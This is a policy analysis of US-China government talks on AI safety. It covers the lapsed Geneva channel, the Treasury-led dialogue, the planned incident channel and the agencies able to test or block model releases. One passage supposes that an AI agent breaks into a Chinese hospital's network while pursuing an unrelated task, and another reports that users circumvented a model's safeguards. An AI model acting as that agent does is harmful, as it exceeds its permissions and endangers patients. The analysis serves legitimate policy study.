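| Leaders | The National Security Council's senior director for technology, and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology | The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Others | Senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies | The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration |
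| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI industry, including chip controls |
| Global rules | A "global consensus", with no endorsement of a leading role for the UN | Rules and standards based on broad consensus, with the UN at the centre |
| Verdict on the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" |

China put the Foreign Ministry department that manages relations with the United States in charge of the talks, rather than the ministry's arms control department, which deals with some AI questions. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier seen talks on climate. The Americans wanted a narrower discussion of safety, misuse and security.

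Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". By Asia Society's count, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries in mid-2026. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments made parallel statements of policy rather than a bargain. Neither government offered to show the other how its nuclear command works, so nobody can check the promise. It is also shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, because both governments already wanted to keep the decision in human hands. Because the leaders made the statement at their own meeting, it is weak evidence that the Geneva channel was working.

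### Why the first channel lapsed

Analysts disagree about what went wrong in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, blame a mismatch between the delegations. They say the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society argues that both sides relied on generalists, and that the channel ended mainly because its participants had neither the technical capacity to assess the most advanced models nor authority over them.

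The two accounts agree about the Chinese leadership but differ over the Americans, partly because they use different definitions of an expert. Chhabra and Center held posts in technology policy. They could explain why a government might worry about AI-designed pathogens, but comparing test results with a Chinese engineer requires different expertise, and neither could order a company to submit a model for testing. Asia Society's account seems more accurate on this point.

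Its account fits the Chinese side less well, since China did bring agencies with real powers. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, must approve generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. But the Foreign Ministry was in charge and had no power to direct those agencies at home.

Better-matched delegations with more engineers would still have disagreed about export controls on chips. China objected to the controls because they were holding back its AI companies.

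Biden left office eight months after the Geneva meeting. The Trump administration was lukewarm about resuming the talks, and its dealings with China centred on chip controls and access to computing power. The change of president is enough to explain why the talks lapsed. Asia Society's explanation still has some support, because the US government's model-testing institute survived the change under a new name (CAISI), while the State Department envoy's position did not. However, the institute has work to do whether or not the two countries are talking. The new administration could have kept the Geneva channel if it had wanted to, but thin staffing made it easy to drop.

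### How AI joined the trade talks

MacCarthy and Schonander date the renewed interest to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Beijing now had a strong reason to ask about American models, and Washington had to consider what would happen when others built similar ones. As with Iraq's chemical weapons and India's nuclear test, the alarming event came before governments chose a venue for talks.

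Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that they had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. Asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). He told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

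China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching statement at the time.

Bessent became the leading American official in the AI talks because they came out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had already put him in charge of. Asia Society adds that he has a long-standing interest in AI. For some months it was less clear who would represent China. MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour in July that Beijing might send Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi's chief of staff and helps oversee internet regulation.

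The first session took place on 20 September, during Bessent's trade consultations with Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, similar to the descriptions given after the Geneva talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent spent that weekend working mainly on a line for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents.

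### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi came to the White House four days later. Trump did not expect new guardrails. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Both governments still announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

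| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

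The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list kept "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, but he uses it for AI in general, so the difference is probably harmless for now. It could matter if lawyers had to decide which accidents the channel covers, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, the American wording would not cover an ordinary chatbot that leaked instructions for a nerve agent, while the Chinese wording would.

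The gaps the two texts share are more serious. Neither names an agency on either side, defines an incident or mentions testing. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what sort of event would justify using the channel or what one government would tell the other. Bessent later said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models. But on 17 November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

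An AI channel needs rules for companies as well as for duty officers, because private companies may be the main source of information, which was seldom true for earlier hotlines. For example, an American company's AI agent might break into a Chinese hospital's network while trying to finish an unrelated task. The company may well be the first to notice, and the September agreement does not require it to tell the US government. If the government does find out, an official has to decide whether a break-in at one hospital is serious enough to warn Beijing, and whether the warning may name the company. If the hospital notices first, Chinese investigators may suspect American spies and would need a quick answer from someone who can find out what the agent was doing.

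The two militaries separately agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An accident involving a military AI system might be handled through the military channel instead, and the governments have not explained how the two channels would work together.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups it set up, which could help keep disputes from growing. AI came seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, after cooperation against drugs and just before the lease of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta.

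### Comparing tests, and the "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he thought the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings.

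In such an exchange, American testers could explain how they test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, including which tools they give it and how long they keep trying, and Chinese testers could do the same. Neither side would need to hand over a model. Sharing methods would be useful because small differences in method can change a result, as the testing institutes' first joint exercise showed.

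The danger of hacking brought the two governments back to talks, but American officials may be able to discuss very little of how they measure models' hacking skills. Under an executive order of June 2026, American security agencies are drawing up a test of those skills, which is classified because its thresholds could reveal what the agencies can do. Asia Society suggests that misuse of AI for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons may be an easier place to start, because neither country wants such knowledge to spread. China's official AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, already lists these dangers.

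The second difficulty is access. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model without using it. That is a reasonable scientific point, but officials in Washington can easily interpret it as a request for American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander want access to American models kept off the agenda.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the phrase meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include the phrase "minimum guardrails". It reports that Xi asked for closer communication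 on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

The next day, Bessent described a more definite result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. In the same interview, he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first version but satisfy the second. Both go beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account mentions only human control of AI in general, so the evidence for the military promise is Bessent's description.

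It is unclear whether officials held the exchange promised for November. The Korea Times took the September wording to refer to the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of experts. Neither indicates who would have attended one or whether the incident channel has started to work.

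### Access and bargaining power

The best reason to negotiate through the Treasury is that Bessent can reach the president. Asia Society describes the Treasury as close to Trump and much more influential in the government than the White House cyber office, which also wanted to lead on AI. He Lifeng can also take proposals to his country's leaders, because he belongs to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Their teams also meet regularly for other reasons. The two presidents made an announcement on AI within a week of the first session on it, whereas the Geneva officials met only once. But the presidents agreed only to keep talking and to set up a communication line, which makes the speed less impressive.

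Trade officials can also offer what the other side wants. American suppliers made inspections a condition of nuclear trade in the 1960s, and the threat of sanctions brought a Chinese envoy to Washington in 2015. In a similar bargain on AI, the United States might let China buy better chips if China required its companies to test models for dangerous biological knowledge before publishing them. Testing after publication would be too late because most Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and change them.

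Whether this bargaining power is worth having depends on what the talks are for. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides should compare methods rather than negotiate. Each side would describe the methods it uses against a short list of technical risks, and would adopt better ones because they work, not in exchange for concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading chips for limits on open models because China would see such limits as an attempt to hold back its industry. On this view, trade officials are useful only for the access they bring, and they may tempt both sides to haggle.

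Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes the talks will go further and produce agreements that constrain China's AI development to some extent and American capabilities modestly. He too would keep export controls out of the talks, because he wants the United States to preserve the largest lead it can. This position is hard to put into practice because a government that asks a rival to limit itself usually has to offer something in return, and China has asked most persistently for chips. The United States could offer to limit its own AI development instead, but each side would then need a way to check the other's compliance, and neither government has proposed one.

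Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, takes a position between these two. He thinks the governments could agree on red lines for matters such as AI-enabled hacking and stolen models, and manage crises when someone crosses them. The talks would need to include intelligence officials and people from the AI companies, who are not normally part of trade delegations.

### What the Treasury and He Lifeng lack

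The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part in the talks. The Commerce Department houses both CAISI, which has the government's largest group of model testers, and the office that controls chip exports. Bessent therefore depends on Commerce for experts and for decisions on chip exports, the subject most likely to upset his Chinese counterparts.

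CAISI has also had a difficult year. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Its staff could still advise Bessent, but they have had little serious contact with the Chinese AI safety researchers they most need to know, even at international meetings that both attended.

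He Lifeng is in a similarly awkward position. He is responsible for finance and trade and has allies in the state planning commission, but other leaders supervise the bodies that matter most for AI. Ding Xuexiang handles science and technology policy, Zhang Guoqing supervises the industry ministry, and Cai Qi is involved in internet regulation. The armed forces answer to a separate chain of command. Bessent announced an understanding on military AI that neither he nor He Lifeng could carry out. The security chief who negotiated the 2015 promise on cyber theft did not command the military hackers either.

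These weaknesses would matter less if trade officials only arranged the talks and left most of them to testers. Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, and its researchers would have plenty to discuss with CAISI's. Finding an official Chinese counterpart for CAISI is harder, because the China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions and doesn't test models itself.

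### The chip restrictions of 16 November

If AI is part of trade talks, a trade dispute could stop both. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China had answered an earlier extension of American controls, in 2025, with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, but this time Xi met Trump as planned. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Xi also asked for more communication on AI safety.

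The talks between leaders survived a trade dispute about AI itself, which is encouraging, but this was a fairly mild test. Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific region and would have spoiled his own summit by quarrelling with the most important guest. He also wanted tariff cuts that the two sides had not yet completed. The chips may also have mattered less to China than before. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were placing few orders even for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they may buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. A refusal to send experts to a technical session would be much less visible than a cancelled summit, and it is not known whether such a session took place.

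The episode also casts doubt on the bargaining argument. If Washington had meant to trade chips for progress on AI safety, the days before a summit would have been a good time to make an offer, but it tightened the controls instead. Neither government has announced any Chinese concession on AI in return for American trade policy. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. The administration has kept chips and safety separate, much as MacCarthy and Schonander recommended, although the same man discusses both with China. So far the trade channel has been useful because it gives access to leaders rather than leverage.

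Bessent also does not control the measures that might wreck his talks. He had voiced disagreements with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen and said everyone was following Trump's instructions. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether an assurance from the Treasury would hold until the next meeting.

Disputes over chip controls would have affected the AI talks even in a separate diplomatic channel. In Geneva, Chinese officials complained about the controls to US officials who had no mandate to bargain over them, which contributed to the discussion stalling. Trade officials can at least move such complaints to another session and return to discussing AI safety. However, if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks lose their venue.

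Disputes over tariffs or chips could disrupt the AI talks fairly soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expected them to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the new chip curbs and political change in Washington would further strain relations. The September agreement set a date for only one more exchange on AI. The two governments could protect the talks by agreeing on a fixed schedule of meetings for their technical experts and a rule that neither side may cancel a session over tariffs or chips. American and Soviet admirals held their yearly meeting in 1980 even though their governments were barely speaking.

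## Which venue fits which kind of agreement on testing and releasing AI models

Regular meetings help only if the people who attend can carry out what they agree to. An agreement on AI models requires people who can test a model and people who can stop a company from releasing it, and in both the United States and China these are mostly different people.

### Who can stop a release in the United States

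CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tests models before release only with the companies' consent. According to Asia Society, Google, Microsoft and xAI now have arrangements with it, as do OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI can recommend changes but cannot order a company to delay a release.

The Energy Department's expertise is narrower. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in top-secret facilities to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society reports that no other part of the government has run ongoing classified tests of advanced models.

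On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to AI models. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills and decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, therefore also helps set a US threshold for dangerous models. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

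All of this is voluntary, and the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a legal commentary site, notes that Trump would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still builds what a mandatory system would need most, a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

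Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Claude Fable 5, by using export-control law to restrict foreign access to them. Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, on 9 June. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, as MacCarthy and Schonander reported.

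The department apparently acted on a report from Amazon that users could get around the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and outsiders could not tell whether the government feared the model or disliked the company. The legal basis was also weak. Giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the answers a model might give do not exist yet, and that the department has held that potential access does not count as an export. The Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make a model work, on the control list.

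Later in June, government pressure led OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). So Washington can hold back a model. But the Commerce Department used its export-control powers in June without a formal finding from its own testers, so a foreign government could not have learned from the episode what the United States considers too dangerous to release.

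### Who can stop a release in China

China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has clearer powers. It runs mandatory registration and testing of AI models before deployment. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, it built this system mainly to keep models from producing politically unwelcome content. In the past two years it has turned to other risks, including AI-enabled hacking and psychological harm. A standards committee under it has set up a working group that is likely to become important for the most serious risks. The regulator could probably add a test for dangerous biological knowledge to its existing approval process, whereas the United States would first have to create a process.

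The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning commission, coordinates AI policy across the ministries. The country's leaders apparently gave it this role after the release of ChatGPT, but they never announced it, and Sheehan does not know how well the coordination works. Vice Premier He Lifeng was a deputy head and then head of the commission between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé leads it now. This gives him an informal way to reach AI agencies he does not supervise.

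China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list to reduce the risk that AI escapes control or spreads improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Depending on the final wording, this could also give the commerce ministry new power to decide which technical details Chinese companies and testers may share abroad.

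The gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society describes therefore differs between the United States and China. American testers know the leading models well and work closely with the companies, but have no power over releases. The Chinese regulator has that power, but most of its experience is in checking political content. Chinese laboratories that study dangerous capabilities cannot hold up a release, and they do not seem to have CAISI's links with biosecurity experts or its close contact with developers.

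### Four agreements, from easiest to hardest

| Agreement | Who must take part | Are two states enough? | What needs checking | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | A duty office in each country, cyber-defence agencies, developers | Yes, at first | Whether someone answers and companies report | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 |
| Exchange of test methods | CAISI, American nuclear laboratories, Chinese standards bodies and laboratories, developers' own testers | Yes | Whether both sides get similar results | Conference of Experts, 1958 |
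| Notice of release, with shared danger thresholds | Agencies that set thresholds, the Cyberspace Administration, all leading developers | Only for a start | Whether the developer released the model it tested | Chemical weapons declarations |
| Binding limits on release | Both leaders, Congress, the Chinese regulator, developers, other states with advanced AI or chips | No | Tests, releases and large training runs | Chemical weapons inspections |

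**Warning of incidents.** Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the planned US-China incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other. The channel does not restrain either country's AI development or change which is ahead, so it needs no inspectors. Trade officials can negotiate the channel but should not operate it. For hacking incidents, the American cyber-defence agency, CISA, and China's computer emergency centre, CNCERT, would be better operators because they already respond to attacks. Each government would also have to require its companies to report incidents.

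The American and Soviet navies offer the best precedent, because practitioners on both sides reviewed complaints every year. But an admiral could order the ships involved to behave differently, and CISA has no such authority over an AI company's agents.

**Exchange of test methods.** MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the United States and China compare how they test models for hacking, help with weapons, and unreliability that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would also compare ways of making models safer. American testers would not need to open their companies' models, because both countries could run their own tests on the same open Chinese model and compare results. If the Americans found a danger that the Chinese missed, the two teams could work out which difference in method explained it.

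After scientists agreed in 1958 on how to detect nuclear tests, American secrecy hid a large error for years. The classified American test of AI models' hacking skills could hide errors in the same way. A test of weapons knowledge is also hard to share, because its questions and correct answers may be dangerous. Testers could instead share how much time and help they give a model, and how they score it.

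Under an agreement on notice of release, each government would tell the others when one of its developers was about to release a model above a shared danger threshold. All the leading developers would have to take part, because any that stayed out could release a dangerous model without notice. Two states could start the agreement, but it would not then cover a developer in Britain or France.

Chemical companies have a similar duty to declare production above a certain tonnage. A tonne is the same everywhere, but an AI test score depends on the tools and time that testers allow. An agreement that sets a threshold score would therefore have to specify the whole testing procedure. Otherwise the parties could argue over what the threshold covers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for years after their negotiators failed to define a heavy missile in 1972.

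Checking that the released model is the one that was tested would be easier for open models. A developer could give both governments a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, and anyone could check the published file against that fingerprint. With a closed model, the other country would have to rely on the developer or the developer's government. Notice of an open model must come before publication, because its developer could not withdraw it afterwards as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

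Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss release restrictions only after a long period of building confidence. As a middle course, the two governments could exchange release notices while each still used its own threshold. They would then see how far apart their standards were before negotiating a common one.

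**Binding limits on release.** Congress would probably have to pass a law before an American president could reliably promise to block the release of dangerous models. The June order rules out licensing, and a court might not accept export controls as a permanent substitute. China could make the promise more easily because its regulator already has an approval system, but Americans would doubt that China was enforcing the rule against its leading companies.

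The limits would eventually have to cover other countries that have advanced developers or supply chip-making machines. Governments would also have to look for undeclared large training runs. A limit on release would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, for example to help build the next one.

The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention's factory inspections, but a model has no quantity that inspectors could compare with a company's records.

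Analysts disagree about how to get China to accept limits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants the talks kept separate from the economic contest and would settle for each side knowing what the other fears and is doing about it. Thorbecke notes that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks may be another attempt to contain the country.

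The threat of US sanctions led to the 2015 understanding on cyber theft, but China's promise did not last. Trade pressure might therefore get China to sign an agreement on AI models, but China would need a reason to stay in it once the threat had passed. In any case, binding limits are unlikely while Trump opposes strong regulation of AI.

### A dangerous result three weeks before release

Suppose an American company, Larkfield, is three weeks from releasing a model. Its testers ask 40 biology graduates to plan a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as making a dangerous virus. Half can use the model, and the other half can use only a search engine. Experts judge that 14 of the 20 with the model produced a workable plan, compared with 5 of the 20 without it. Larkfield's previous model had made no difference.

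Larkfield does not have to tell the government. The June order's framework is voluntary, and its test covers hacking, not biology. But the company has an agreement with CAISI, which repeats the experiment and gets a similar result. CAISI cannot order a delay, but Larkfield decides to postpone the release and adds a filter that blocks such questions.

Someone then has to decide whether to warn China. A Chinese developer may be only months away from a similar model, and if it publishes the weights, people anywhere can use them. But a warning would also reveal to a rival what American models can do, so intelligence officials might object. CAISI has no authority to settle that argument, and the September agreement between Trump and Xi does not specify who does. The agreement may not apply anyway, because it covers "incidents" and so far there has only been a test.

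If the White House approves a warning, the warning could state that a new model gives non-specialists substantial help with one kind of biological work. It could describe the experiment, the size of the effect and the filter that worked, but it would leave out the questions, the model's answers and Larkfield's name. Lawyers would first have to check that the warning did not need an export licence.

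The warning goes to He Lifeng's staff, who cannot assess it and have to pass it to the Cyberspace Administration, which can hold up the registration of a Chinese model, and to a laboratory that can repeat the test. If the laboratory gives its volunteers two hours instead of the two days the Americans allowed, and finds no effect, Chinese officials might conclude that the United States invented the danger to slow Chinese companies down, and take the next warning less seriously.

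If the two countries' testers had already compared methods, the laboratory would have known to allow two days. Useful warnings therefore depend partly on exchanging test methods, although that looks like the harder agreement to reach. The governments should also widen the channel to cover serious test results, and decide in advance who may approve a warning and who receives it.

### Who should talk to whom

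Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers He Lifeng the logical counterpart for Bessent and the NDRC a logical leader for the Chinese delegation. The Cyberspace Administration could lead a working group on testing, but Sheehan would not expect it to lead the whole delegation because it has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials. He recommends the science ministry, which advises China's top leaders, for the long-term direction of AI research.

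Asia Society is less convinced by the planning commission, which works on data centres and industrial policy rather than the safety of advanced models. It pays more attention to Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, who could bring the internet regulator's warnings to Xi quickly. MacCarthy and Schonander fear that Cai's presence would make the first meeting political. They accept that if he attends, the United States would have to send someone of similar standing, but they want technical experts there too.

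Part of this disagreement comes from treating the talks as one negotiation. Cai would be valuable for approving a limit on releases but of little use in discussing how to score a biology test. Asia Society itself expects a layered arrangement to develop over at least one or two years, with expert bodies comparing tests under the supervision of diplomatic and security officials. Such an arrangement fits the four agreements better than a single delegation would. Testers could share Larkfield's result within days, while people who can commit their governments decided what to do about it.

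The analysts also differ over the role of arms control officials. Sheehan expects that if the Chinese Foreign Ministry leads, it will use its arms control department, which coordinates the ministry's work on AI. He thinks this would be an improvement on 2024. Asia Society considers the State Department's arms control bureau the natural choice for military questions, but doubts that an arms control approach would work for testing and releasing models, because so much money depends on those models.

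### Do arms control precedents apply to AI?

That doubt is part of a wider objection. Governments built or paid for nuclear weapons, but private companies develop advanced AI. New models appear every few months, while treaties take years. And anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

Like AI companies, chemical companies were private, and they let inspectors try out the rules before governments finished writing them. But chemical companies earned very little from anything the treaty banned, whereas an AI company's most dangerous model may also be its most profitable. AI companies will therefore probably resist limits on release much harder than the chemical industry resisted inspections. They have less reason to resist an exchange of test methods.

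Speed matters less if an agreement separates its aims from its tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general definition covered the Novichok nerve agents long before members listed them. An AI agreement could define danger in the same way, by what a model enables a person to do, and let a technical group change the tests without members having to sign a new agreement. That group would have to work faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement's members, who took four years to correct one entry on hacking software.

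Copying is a much more serious problem for limits on release. Because weights can be copied, they are more like bacteria than plutonium, and governments have never agreed on how to check for biological weapons. An agreement to limit release would have to take effect before a developer publishes its weights, protect those weights from theft, and focus on things that are harder to copy or hide, such as large groups of chips. But copying does not weaken an agreement to exchange warnings or test methods, since each government wants the other to use what it receives.

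### Rules at home

Sheehan thinks that, for now, what countries do at home will matter more than any agreement between them. He expects some light coordination, but not promises of the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too". He calls this parallel action, a term MacCarthy and Schonander borrow in their plan for comparing methods.

Past cases give this view some support. Negotiators wrote the Biological Weapons Convention quickly because the United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own. China introduced its registration rules and the United States introduced its voluntary tests, and neither country asked the other for anything in return.

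Parallel action becomes harder when a safeguard is expensive. Testing a model costs a company little compared with training it, but if the company holds back a finished model, it may lose customers to a foreign competitor. Wagman argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A government can therefore act alone to introduce testing, but it would probably struggle to keep a strict limit on releases for long unless its main rival had one too.

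Domestic rules also determine what a government can offer abroad. The Trump administration reportedly completed its framework for early access in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Until China can read the American safeguards, it cannot match them. Washington could publish the parts that do not reveal its hacking abilities, and Congress could require developers to report dangerous test results. Without such a law, a company in Larkfield's position could withhold its finding, and the government would have nothing to send to Beijing.
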